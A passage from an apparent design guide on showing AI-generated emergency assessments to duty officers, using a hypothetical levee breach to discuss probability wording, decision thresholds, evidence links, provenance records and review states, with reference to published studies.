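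Official scales try to solve this by tying words to numbers. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for exchanging warnings between agencies and alerting systems, has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty. The certainty field takes one of five values: Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely or Unknown. "Likely" means a probability above about 50 percent, "Possible" means 50 percent or less, and "Unlikely" means close to zero. According to the code of docs.rs' *oasiscap 0.2.0*, a software library for such alerts, an older value, "Very Likely", is now equivalent to "Likely". The field therefore cannot distinguish a 95 percent chance from a 55 percent one.

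Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, divides probability into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Analysts may also state a confidence level for the judgement itself, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood, so that readers don't confuse the two.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also uses two scales. Its likelihood terms overlap, so "likely" covers 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" covers 90 to 100 percent. Its five confidence levels, from very low to very high, reflect how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees.

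| Scale | Word for a 16% chance | Meaning of "likely" | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Alerting Protocol | Possible | Above about 50% | None |
| Directive 203 | Very unlikely | 55–80% | Separate confidence level |
| IPCC | Unlikely | 66–100% | Five levels, based on amount and agreement |

The levee claim gets a different word on each scale. An officer may check the levee if the claim is labeled "possible" but move on if it is labeled "very unlikely", so a warning's effect can change just because it moves from one agency's scale to another's.

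People can misread probability words even when a published scale defines them. In a 24-country study published by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Their estimates varied widely and tended to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought the estimates closer to the intended meaning, but people still disagreed. An officer working at 02:10 won't look up a conversion table, so each probability phrase needs its numerical range beside it.

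### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

An operator can compare a percentage directly with a threshold for action, but cannot do this with a word. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found the percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had calculated them.

The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw no confidence rating, and others saw one as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a phrase about how well sources agreed. Plain labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, despite what the interviewees had preferred. But none of the four formats was better than the others at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that ability matters more to an agency than trust.

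A high rating raised an answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Being correct raised it by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers had given high and low ratings to both right and wrong answers, so a high rating on a wrong answer was enough to offset whatever participants noticed for themselves.

Trust fell most when a wrong answer had a high confidence rating. Warren and colleagues infer that cautious ratings may be preferable when people use chatbots to look things up. That is sensible for low-stakes questions, but deliberately understating the probability that a levee will fail could prevent an evacuation that the true figure would justify. The display should therefore show the best estimate, and any caution should be built into the threshold for acting.

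A frequency, such as "16 in 100 sections flagged on nights like this have breached", names the group of cases behind the number. A bare "16%" leaves readers to guess the group, and some may think 16 percent of the levee is damaged. Zhang and colleagues used the form "correct N times out of 10", citing earlier work in which people understood frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare it with a percentage themselves. Tenths are too coarse here, because 14 percent would become 1 in 10 and 16 percent 2 in 10. A hurried reader may struggle to rank "1 in 6" against "3 in 50", so every claim on the screen should use the same denominator. If a figure is calculated rather than counted from real cases, the screen should show "estimated" beside it.

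Ranges work well for river heights and arrival times but less well for the probability of a single event. The levee estimate could run from 2 to 50 percent, depending on the assumed breach rate, and an officer in a hurry may pick whichever end supports the decision they already favor. For a yes-or-no claim, one figure with a plain description of the evidence is easier to use, and operators who have time to study the range can tap to see it.

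### Colours and hidden results

Colour is attractive on a crowded map because operators don't have to read it. *Development of a User Interface for the Enrichment of Situational Awareness* (Oliveira, Jorge and colleagues, 2016) describes a display designed for emergency calls to the São Paulo State Police. Each incoming report gets a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how complete, recent and certain the information is, and the colour moves from red towards green as the score rises.

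The scheme has a serious drawback for emergencies, where red usually means danger. A confirmed levee breach would be green because the information about it is excellent, while a vague report of a stolen bicycle would be red. An operator could also mistake a quality score of 80 for an 80 percent chance. Oliveira and colleagues cite advice to show reliability by lightness, with lighter shades for more reliable items. This would leave hue free for severity, although an operator glancing at a map could still confuse pale orange with yellow. Oliveira and colleagues also observe that people tend to treat a missing reading as good news, and recommend marking where readings are missing. The levee display should therefore say "no forecast for Zone 4", because an operator could take a blank space as reassurance.

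Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting doubtful passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct output.

Hiding improbable claims is the most drastic option. A filter that hides claims below 50 percent would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide the levee breach, and the officer would have no way to disagree with that. Whoever set the filter, quite possibly a vendor who has never seen the levee, would in effect have set the county's evacuation policy.

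*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers*, by Lee and Byon, describes a model that processes the live transcript of a police call and shows the call taker a list of the types of emergency it may concern. The model's uncertainty determines which types appear and how many. An unclear call could therefore produce several types where an ordinary classifier would give one wrong category. However, the list would be longest when the caller is hardest to understand and the call taker has the least attention to spare. Lee and Byon evaluated the system on data from real police calls, which tests the model's predictions but not the decisions of people who use them.

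### Whether the display changes decisions

The most relevant experiments concern icy roads. In 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had participants act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting before a cold night. Salting cost much less than the penalty for leaving an icy road untreated, so it was worth paying for even when frost was fairly unlikely. Participants who saw a probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature, salting more often when it was needed and less often when it was not. They also trusted the forecast more, and larger forecast errors discouraged them less from acting on it.

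This is good evidence that people without special training can use a low probability to justify a precaution. It applies somewhat less strongly to decisions about a levee, because the participants made the same simple choice repeatedly with play money, whereas a duty officer may order only one evacuation in a career.

Confidence figures helped less in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and could then switch to the model's. When they saw the model's confidence, they switched more often if it was above 80 percent. Without the figure, they switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The figure therefore helped them judge when to trust the model, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants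 who rejected a doubtful prediction had no better answer to replace it with. At Mill Road, by contrast, the officer can send a crew to look. The experiment also doesn't show how people treat a 16 percent warning, because the figure was always the model's confidence in the likelier of two answers and so never fell below 50 percent.

Language models can also express doubt in words. In another experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Among participants who were used to seeing the system hedge in general terms, about 33 percent answered correctly when it gave a wrong answer plainly, and 48 percent did when it opened the wrong answer with words such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". When the system was right, the same opening reduced accuracy from 95 to 83 percent. First-person wording, such as "I'm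 not sure, but", reduced accuracy less when the system was right, from 92 to 89 percent, but it also made people less willing to use the system. Participants without the AI system had the highest overall accuracy, at 74 percent.

Those results show how people react to doubt, but not how much well-placed doubt could help, because the researchers expressed doubt about right and wrong answers alike. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to answering that question by comparing a model's internal probabilities with the confidence of people who read only its explanations. On multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, the internal probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 percent of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer 59 percent of the time, where guessing would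 give 50. The internal probabilities contained useful information about the model's errors that readers did not get from its explanations.

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), readers were noticeably better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because few of them knew the subjects. The models are now old, and the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards instead of testing matched wording live. The finding about length is still useful and easy to apply. A weakly supported claim should not get a longer paragraph than a strongly supported one.

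In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also raised participants' confidence without raising their accuracy. Participants knew that the AI system had been right about 76 percent of the time, but their own answers were right only 49.8 percent of the time after they saw its answer, and 48.8 percent when they saw its explanation as well. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered by about 42 percent the odds that they would accept advice that conflicted with their view. A well-presented probability may therefore have little effect on an officer who has already decided that the levee is safe.

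There is little evidence from professionals. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, describe a plan at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to interview analysts in a high-stakes setting about their reactions to several AI outputs shown with uncertainty information. They say it is still unclear how analysts use such information or how it affects their trust. The interviews should help designers find confusing terms, but only an experiment can show whether a display leads to better decisions.

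### When a 16 percent chance justifies acting

A probability becomes useful when the operator can compare it with the point at which action is worth its cost. Suppose that evacuating Zone 4 costs 2 units, counting disruption, money and the danger of moving frail people at night, and that it would avert a loss of 20 units if the flood came. Evacuating is better than doing nothing when

> p × 20 > 2, which means p > 2 / 20 = 10 percent

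where p is the probability of the flood. At 16 percent, evacuation averts an expected loss of 3.2 units for a cost of 2. The breach is five times more likely not to have happened than to have happened, and acting is still the better choice. A label reading "low confidence" could stop the officer from doing so because it offers nothing to compare with the 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that every breach would flood Zone 4, although no forecast supports that. If only half of breaches would flood the zone, the relevant probability is 8 percent, which is below the threshold for evacuating. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets out in time. If evacuation started late and averted only 12 of the 20 units, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent, just above the estimate. The cost of 2 has to include any damage that a false alarm does to the next warning. The calculation also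 requires weighing injuries against disruption on one scale, which is a political judgement that elected officials should make before the storm, with the emergency manager's advice.

The officer can also send a crew to check before deciding whether to evacuate. Suppose that sending the crew means a loss of 0.5 units and settles the question in 21 minutes. Evacuating immediately means a loss of 2 units whatever the crew would have found. Checking first means losing 0.5 units plus a 16 percent chance of losing another 2 by evacuating anyway, for an expected loss of 0.82. It also carries a 16 percent chance of whatever loss the delay causes. Checking first is therefore better unless the delay would lose more than about 7.4 of the 20 units. If the water could cut the only road out within a quarter of an hour, the officer should not wait. Otherwise, the best response to a 16 percent chance is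 to send the crew and prepare the evacuation in the meantime.

With the same figures, if a crew finds any breach in time, each one it finds saves 18 units after the cost of evacuating. Sending a crew is then worth its cost of 0.5 units whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 0.5 / 18, or about 3 percent. A display filter would have to be set no higher than that, because one set at the evacuation threshold would hide claims that justify a visit.

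Evidence strength matters when an officer has time to learn more before deciding, because new information is more likely to move a shaky estimate across the threshold. An officer who must choose immediately between evacuating and doing nothing should treat a well-founded 16 percent and a shaky one alike, provided that each is the best estimate available. The 16 percent assumes that 1 percent of levee sections breach on such nights, and it would fall below the 10 percent threshold if the true rate were less than about 0.6 percent. Calling the county's levee engineer to ask about past breaches could therefore change the decision.

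Neither the probability nor the evidence strength should include severity. If the same flag concerned a side street, where a closure caused a loss of 2 units and averted a loss of 4, the threshold for closing it would be 50 percent and the officer could reasonably leave it open. A display that combined probability, evidence and severity in a single risk score might rank a near-certain blocked street above a possible levee breach, and the operator could not tell which of the three had produced the rank.

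### A layout for the levee claim

For a decision that allows minutes or hours, the screen could show:

> **Possible levee breach at Mill Road**
>
> **If true:** could threaten lives. No forecast shows whether water would reach Zone 4.
>
> **Chance:** about 16 in 100 (16%), estimated
>
> **Evidence:** weak. A detector flagged one satellite image. Nobody has reported seeing a breach.
>
> **Next step:** send a crew to the levee now and prepare to evacuate. Evacuation is worth its cost above a 10% chance of flooding in Zone 4.
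>
> **Checked by:** nobody yet

The consequence comes before the chance so that the officer does not dismiss a small number before learning what it refers to. If the county's records cannot support the 16 percent, the "Chance" line should read "no reliable probability" and the rest can stay as it is. Much of this layout rests on judgement:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A number beside the word "possible" | Experiment: Budescu and colleagues on adding numbers to words; Joslyn and LeClerc on decisions |
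| Frequency and percentage together | Judgement; Zhang and colleagues used frequencies but did not compare formats |
| "Chance" and "evidence" in place of "confidence" | Eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, and judgement |
| Evidence on a separate line | Judgement, in keeping with Directive 203 and the IPCC |
| Short text, whatever the probability | Experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, on quiz questions |
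| Consequence first, and separate from chance | Judgement; the alerting protocol also separates severity from certainty |
| Threshold printed beside the next step | Arithmetic, with values that the county must choose |
| No colour for probability | Judgement |

A dispatcher who has only seconds to read an assessment needs a single line, such as "Possible levee breach, 16%, weak evidence: send crew". If that is still too long, the percentage should be cut first, because the agency has already decided to send a crew for this kind of claim.

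## Linking each claim to its evidence

An officer who reads "Evidence: weak" beside the levee claim can trust that rating or check the satellite image. A good evidence link makes checking quick enough to be worth doing at 02:10. A list of six sources under the message would be too slow to use, because the officer would have to work out which ones concerned the levee and then search each of those for the relevant part.

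### What a link should open

Each link should belong to one claim and open only the part of the source that bears on it, such as a marked area of an image or the moment in a recording when the caller describes the water. Next to this evidence, the screen should show who or what produced it, when and where, and any later processing. An image needs at least the times it was taken and delivered, because one delivered at 02:00 but taken at 01:40 shows the levee as it was 20 minutes earlier.

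A record for the breach claim could look like this, with invented times:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | MR-2: The Mill Road levee has breached (inference) |
| Link opens | The flagged area of the satellite image, beside an earlier image of the same section |
| Source | One satellite image and one detector |
| Time | Image taken 01:40, flagged 01:55, claim written 02:10 |
| Place | Levee section beside Mill Road, marked on a map |
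| Processing | The detector flagged the area, and the language model turned the flag into "has breached" |
| Other evidence | Emergency call, 01:58: reports water on the road and does not mention the levee |
| Missing | Any sighting of the levee itself |

The earlier image is there because most duty officers cannot interpret a single satellite image, but many can spot a difference between two. The link to the call has to open the whole recording, because an excerpt cannot show that the caller never mentioned the levee.

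### Storing the record

The operator sees a few lines, but the system needs a fuller history behind them. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes such histories with three kinds of element. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed features, such as an image or a claim. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as a detector does when it scans an image. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. In the standard's notation, part of the Mill Road record would be:

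```
entity(image)
entity(flag)
entity(breach_claim)
activity(detection)
agent(detector, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
used(detection, image, -)
wasGeneratedBy(flag, detection, -)
wasAssociatedWith(detection, detector, -)
wasDerivedFrom(breach_claim, flag)
wasDerivedFrom(post_2, video, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])
```

The detector used the image and generated the flag, and the claim derives from the flag. The last line records that the second social-media post copied the video. Developers can build such records with prov, a Python library. They have to add local details such as levee section numbers, because the standard is not specific to any field.

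Two of the standard's definitions suit emergency work. The first treats "primary source" as a relation between two things, so the emergency call can be a primary source for the water on the road without being one for the breach. The second gives an entity fixed features, so a gauge's web page at 02:05 is a different entity from the same page at 02:20. The system should therefore save the reading as well as the page's address.

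Derivation is harder to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the language model received all six items, but this does not show which of them led it to write "breached". A developer who records that the claim derives from the flag is making a judgement that the system's log cannot prove. A safer record lists everything the model received and, separately, the passages that support the claim when someone checks the claim against them.

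### Keeping the record attached to a copy

The officer may paste the claim into a briefing, a colleague may put it on a map, and someone may read it over the radio. If the link to the evidence exists only on the original screen, it is lost each time, much as the report on the Chinese ship no longer showed that a chatbot had inferred the ship's cargo.

The simplest way to keep a claim linked to its evidence is to add a short source note in ordinary text, followed by an identifier: "Possible levee breach, inferred from one satellite image taken at 01:40 (MR-2)." Anyone with access can use the identifier to find the full record, and a crew without a network connection can still understand the note. On a map, the note should be part of the visible label, because people share screenshots, where links don't work. Over the radio, the speaker can drop the identifier but should keep "from one satellite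 image".

The software can also record each briefing or map as a new entity derived from the claim, marking exact copies as quotations and edited ones as revisions. If someone shortens "possible levee breach" to "levee breach", a reader can still find the original wording, but only by looking up the identifier. These measures are proposals, and their value depends on staff leaving the note in place.

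### Sources that do not exist

A link between a claim and its source can look sound when it isn't. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, distinguishes whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. An ordinary citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably.

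*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses did not open. For 3 to 13 percent, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. The paper classifies these addresses as invented, though some may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

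Knowing whether a dead link's page was invented or has since vanished helps an agency decide what to fix. All the dead links from four OpenAI search models pointed to invented pages. About two thirds of those from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, pointed to pages that had once existed, so saved copies would have fixed most of them. When three models could run a link checker and correct their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent. The checker could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

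An emergency tool can avoid most of this by accepting only links to items in the agency's own store of calls, images and logs.

### Sources that do not support the claim

Cited pages often do not support the claim, even when the link works and the page is relevant. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that required cited reports. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to relevant content. The cited pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the factual statements, depending on the model.

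When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The test covered only two models, but it is a reason to give a summarising tool the relevant records rather than everything the agency holds.

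The figures may be somewhat too low because the language model that judged the citations, after calibration against human review, marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation that supported the last sentence could be counted as not supporting the others. Even so, *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a similar range, with citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent for AI search engines and 31 to 79 percent in a comparison of mainly deep research agents.

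SourceCheckup, a test for medical answers, checks both single statements and whole responses. Its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes an automated framework that creates medical questions and scores how well the sources in a model's answers support them. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors' independent assessments agreed with the framework's results. According to Everything PR, a public-relations news site, nearly half of the full responses in the published result were not fully supported. This standard is strict because one unsupported statement fails the whole response.

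All these tests used open questions and mostly web pages, so they do not give an error rate for a tool that summarises a radio log. They do show that an agency should have a person or an automatic support checker compare the linked passage with the claim, rather than only check that the link opens.

### Sources that are wrong or out of date

A citation can pass both of those tests and still mislead if its source is out of date. For example, a link may correctly open a county table that supports the claim that Zone 4 has a population of 1,200, but the count may predate a new housing estate. Similarly, the link to the satellite image would still open and show the flagged area after the crew's report at 02:31.

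The display should show how old the evidence is, and the agency can set an age limit for each kind of evidence. A reading from a fast-rising river may be useless after 15 minutes, while a population table can stay useful for years. Age limits do not catch evidence that was wrong from the start, such as a reading from a gauge jammed by debris, so the operator also needs a separate source to check it against.

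### Whether links prompt checking

Links help people who have a reason to check. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had people answer questions about medical notes using summaries by GPT-4. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions whose answers depended on an error in the summary, the 20 participants analysed were correct 70 percent of the time with the links and 12.5 percent without. They took an average of 1.8 minutes with the links and 2.9 without.

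Participants were no more confident with the links than without them, so those who missed the errors had little idea that they had. Experts reviewed 159 links and found that 12 were wrong and 18 matched the meaning only loosely. The questions were deliberately tricky and required participants to compare the summary with the note. An operator without such a question to answer may never open the link.

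An experiment at the University of the Arts London comes closer to showing what people do when checking is optional. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals, including journalists and documentary makers, develop climate stories with an AI assistant. Each participant used two versions of the assistant for 20 minutes each, in varying order. Both versions included quotations from a library of 162 documents, with numbered citations that opened the source. One also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source, and a click opened the document at the exact passage.

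| Average per person | Ordinary citations | Links to exact quotations | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the pointer rested on a citation or underline | 3.5 | 21.4 | Very unlikely |
| Sources opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Time with sources open | 105 seconds | 192 seconds | Yes |
| Looks of under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Unlikely |
| Trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.6 | 5.1 | Unlikely |

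The sixfold rise in pointer movements overstates the change in checking. About 95 percent of them were on the coloured underlines, which the ordinary version did not have, and a pointer can cross an underline by accident. Even with links to the exact passage, 9 of the 26 participants opened no source, and the average across all 26 was about one source opened for every three questions they asked the assistant.

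Xu and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed errors or used wrong quotations, so the effects on accuracy and reliance are unknown. Because each task had a fixed length, the experiment also cannot show whether the links saved time. The version with links also included a three-dimensional map of the documents, although only six people clicked on it.

The colours directed attention to doubtful quotations. On average, each participant pointed at low-match underlines 3.2 times and high-match ones 0.9 times. The researchers checked all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that were invented. But a green underline shows only that the words appear in the source. An accurate quotation of the Mill Road caller would be green even if the system had placed it under the claim that the levee had breached.

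When links raise trust but don't clearly lead people to read the sources more, they may be reassuring people who never open them. Physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an AI tool's references gave them a sense of security. One described looking at which sources the tool used. This is quicker than reading the cited passage, but it can't show that the passage supports the claim.

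The screen should show the decisive words themselves, such as "Caller, 01:58: 'There's water all over Mill Road,'" so the operator can read them without a click. Agencies should also log how often operators open the evidence before a major action, because links that are almost never opened are not working as a safeguard.

### Rating the source and the information

A genuine, relevant passage is only as good as its source. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War and NATO members use today, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

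| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

A river gauge with a perfect record that suddenly reports an empty river would be rated A5, because the source is reliable but the information is improbable. The Mill Road caller would be rated F1 for the water, since the agency has never dealt with the caller but the report matches a separate video. The caller gets no rating for the breach because they made no claim about it.

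People find it hard to keep the two ratings apart. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested the code with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people, describe earlier studies in which raters mostly chose matching pairs such as B2 or C3. Analysts who judged the same information twice were also less consistent when its ratings clashed, as in A5.

"Reliable" is ambiguous as well. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on probability in intelligence work, cites a warning that one analyst may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and another how likely the claim is to be true given the evidence. The levee detector flags 95 percent of breaches, but only 16 percent of its flags are real breaches, so one person could reasonably give it a B and another an E. A county can store the ratings if it exchanges reports with agencies that use the code, but its operators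 will learn more from a plain description, such as "unknown caller; one video also shows the water".

### One video counted four times

The rating "confirmed by other sources" is justified only if the sources are independent. *From Unreliable Sources* defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. The four posts about Mill Road are not independent because they share one video.

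Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. The satellite flag gave a 16 percent chance of a breach, or odds of 16 to 84. Suppose that such a video is five times as likely to appear if the levee has breached as if it has not. The odds for a breach are then five times higher:

> 16 × 5 : 84 = 80 : 84, and 80 / (80 + 84) = 49 percent

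A system that treats the four posts as four independent sources multiplies by five four times:

> 16 × 5⁴ : 84 = 10,000 : 84, and 10,000 / (10,000 + 84) = 99 percent

Nothing has changed at the levee between these two results, but the false figure could change the decision. The following comparison uses the losses from the earlier evacuation example and assumes that any breach would flood Zone 4. At 99 percent, evacuating immediately means a loss of 2 units and checking first means a loss of about 2.5, so the officer should not wait for the crew. At 49 percent, checking first means a loss of about 1.5 units and remains the better choice if the delay is nearly harmless.

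Software can find many copies by comparing images and tracing reposts to the earliest version, but it can miss copies that have been cropped or re-recorded. When the origin of several posts is unclear, the system should count them once and show the operator that it has done so, for example with the label "one video, shared in four posts".

Even after copies are removed, the remaining reports can overlap in what they show. If the caller and the person who filmed the video acted separately, their reports together are strong evidence of water on the road. They are much weaker evidence of its cause, because both people would have seen the same water if a drain had been blocked. Once the video has established that there is water, the call should barely change the 49 percent. That figure may itself be too high if the detector flagged the image because of the water, since the flag and the video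 would then partly be evidence of the same fact. The probability would then be between 16 and 49 percent.

Agreement between sources is most informative when the detail is hard to guess. *From Unreliable Sources* describes two independent people who each give the same seven-digit number. Neither is reliable, but the chance that they match by luck is one in ten million. Two separate callers who describe a gap at the same spot on the levee would be much stronger evidence of a breach than ten who report a wet road.

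Evidence becomes less reliable when it is retold. If a witness is right half the time and a colleague relays the information correctly nine times in ten, the final report is 45 percent reliable (0.9 × 0.5) by the essay's calculation. The display should therefore link to the call itself rather than to a dispatcher's note about it.

### Contradicting, missing and restricted evidence

Evidence against a claim should appear beside the evidence for it, in type of the same size. The same arithmetic applies to both. If a gauge next to the levee showed a steady level, and that reading were half as likely after a breach as without one, the odds would fall from 80:84 to 40:84 and the probability to 32 percent. A count such as "three sources for, one against" would hide how much weight each source carries, because one engineer standing on an intact levee outweighs any number of videos of the road.

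"No data" is too vague a description of missing evidence. "Nobody has looked at the levee", "a crew looked and found no damage" and "the levee camera is offline" mean different things, and only the crew's finding is evidence against a breach.

Some evidence is private or secret. A call recording may contain a name or medical details, so the operator might see only the sentence about the water while the dispatch centre keeps the full recording. US intelligence standards offer a useful model for classified material. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* explains that these standards require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to separate the underlying information from their assumptions. An agency can often do both without revealing the source.

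When the operator cannot open the evidence, the screen should show this and give the name and phone number of someone who can. A greyed-out link with the word "restricted" could make a claim look better founded than it is. If nobody on duty has access, the operator should treat the claim as one they cannot check before acting.

### What to show an operator who has one minute

One minute is enough to check one thing. Kambhamettu's participants needed 1.8 minutes to answer a question about a flawed summary, even with links and with source texts that were typically about 300 words long. The display should therefore choose the claim that would change the decision if it were false and offer the evidence most likely to disprove it. For Mill Road, that could be:

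For example, a display might show a possible levee breach at Mill Road (MR-2). As supporting evidence, it lists a 30-minute-old satellite image flagged by a detector and one video of water on the road, shared in four posts. It separately lists a 01:58 call that doesn't mention the levee, with the caller's words, "There's water all over Mill Road," and a button to play the call. Under missing evidence, it shows that nobody has looked at the levee.

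An officer can read this in about 20 seconds and use the rest of the minute to play part of the call. A second button can open the satellite image, the video and the full history, for the officer to use while the crew is on its way and for anyone who reviews the decision later. The one-line version for a dispatcher needs no links.

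## Marking what has been reviewed, corrected or withdrawn

The last line of the levee display, "Checked by: nobody yet", is accurate only for the first few minutes. A colleague may then open the image, a second caller may ring or a crew may reach the levee, and the officer needs to see which of these has happened. A short list of review states can show this if everyone in the agency knows what each state permits. The seven states proposed below are based partly on earthquake catalogues and alerting standards, and the time limits are examples for an agency to adjust.

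| State | Who may set it | What it certifies | What the operator may do | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The system | Nothing, because no person has looked | Send someone to check, and prepare. Take bigger steps only under a rule agreed beforehand | When the evidence passes its age limit |
| Under review | The person who takes the claim | A named person has started | The same as for "automatic" | After five minutes without a result, when it returns to "automatic" |
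| Reviewed | A named person trained for that check | Only the checks listed beside it | Rely on the checked parts and treat the rest as automatic | When new evidence arrives or the old evidence passes its age limit |
| Confirmed by independent evidence | A named person, who cites the second source | A separate source observed the same thing | Act on the claim as fact | When conditions could have changed |
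| Disputed | Anyone on duty, or the system | Sources conflict | Keep precautions in place and seek the observation that would settle it | When a named person resolves it. After ten minutes it goes to a supervisor |
| Superseded | The system or a reviewer | A newer version exists | Use the newer version | Never |
| Withdrawn | The duty officer, with a reason | The claim was false or never had enough support | Stop actions that depend on it and tell everyone who received it | Never. New evidence starts a new claim |

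The system can automatically mark a claim as disputed, but only a named person can mark it as reviewed or confirmed, because those states allow more to be done with the claim. Withdrawing a claim also requires a person, because it removes a warning.

### What "reviewed" has to name

Seismology has labelled machine output for longer than most fields. *ComCat Event Terms*, a glossary for the US Geological Survey's earthquake catalogue, lists three typical statuses: automatic, reviewed and deleted. Automatic records come straight from software. "Reviewed" means that a person has looked at the record, but it does not show whether they did a quick validity check, a careful reanalysis or something in between.

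*QuakeML BED*, the specification of a format for exchanging earthquake records, has one field for whether a person or a program made the evaluation (manual or automatic) and another for what stage it has reached (preliminary, confirmed, reviewed, final or rejected). The data service described in gempa's *FDSNWS* lets users filter events by either field and request a particular revision. This detail can be lost when a record moves to another system. Under the conversion rule in USGS's *Quakeml to Product Conversion (DRAFT)*, every manual record becomes "reviewed" and every other record becomes "automatic", so a seismologist's preliminary solution gets the same label as a final one.

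A reviewer can also approve an event that never happened. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* describes a magnitude 5.9 earthquake off Oregon in April 2012. An automatic system in northern California recorded it as a separate, smaller earthquake hundreds of kilometres away. The duty seismologist did not recognise the mistake and issued a "reviewed" version of the false record, which was deleted about 11 minutes after the seismologist first responded. The correct location was already on the same public website, so comparing the record with other recent earthquakes could have exposed the error.

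In Utah in August 2010, software reported two nearly simultaneous earthquakes. One staff member confirmed the first as real. A colleague examining the second found that it was a foreshock and a main shock near Cedar City. When the two compared notes, they realised that the first earthquake had not happened, and they cancelled it about 35 minutes after it was confirmed. The colleague was a useful second reviewer because he or she had been working on different data.

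The label should therefore list what the reviewer checked. For the levee, it could read, "Reviewed 02:16 by the duty officer: call played, image compared with an earlier one. Nobody has seen the levee." This takes longer to read than "reviewed", but it stops the next reader from assuming that someone has been to the site.

### Why review should not silently raise the probability

After a person approves a claim, it is tempting to show a higher probability. How much higher depends on how well reviewers can tell true claims from false ones, which the agency has to measure. Suppose that the county's reviewers, looking at flagged night images, approve 90 percent of those that show a real breach and 60 percent of those that don't. Starting from the 16 percent chance of a breach, an approval gives

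> 16 × 0.9 : 84 × 0.6 = 14.4 : 50.4, and 14.4 / (14.4 + 50.4) = 22 percent

The reviewer's approval raised the probability of a breach by six percentage points, from 16 to 22 percent. If reviewers approved every image, approval would add nothing. After a rejection, the odds of a breach are 16 × 0.1 to 84 × 0.4, a probability of about 5 percent. This is still above the 3 percent at which sending a crew was justified, so a reviewer's failure to see a breach is no reason to keep the crew at the station.

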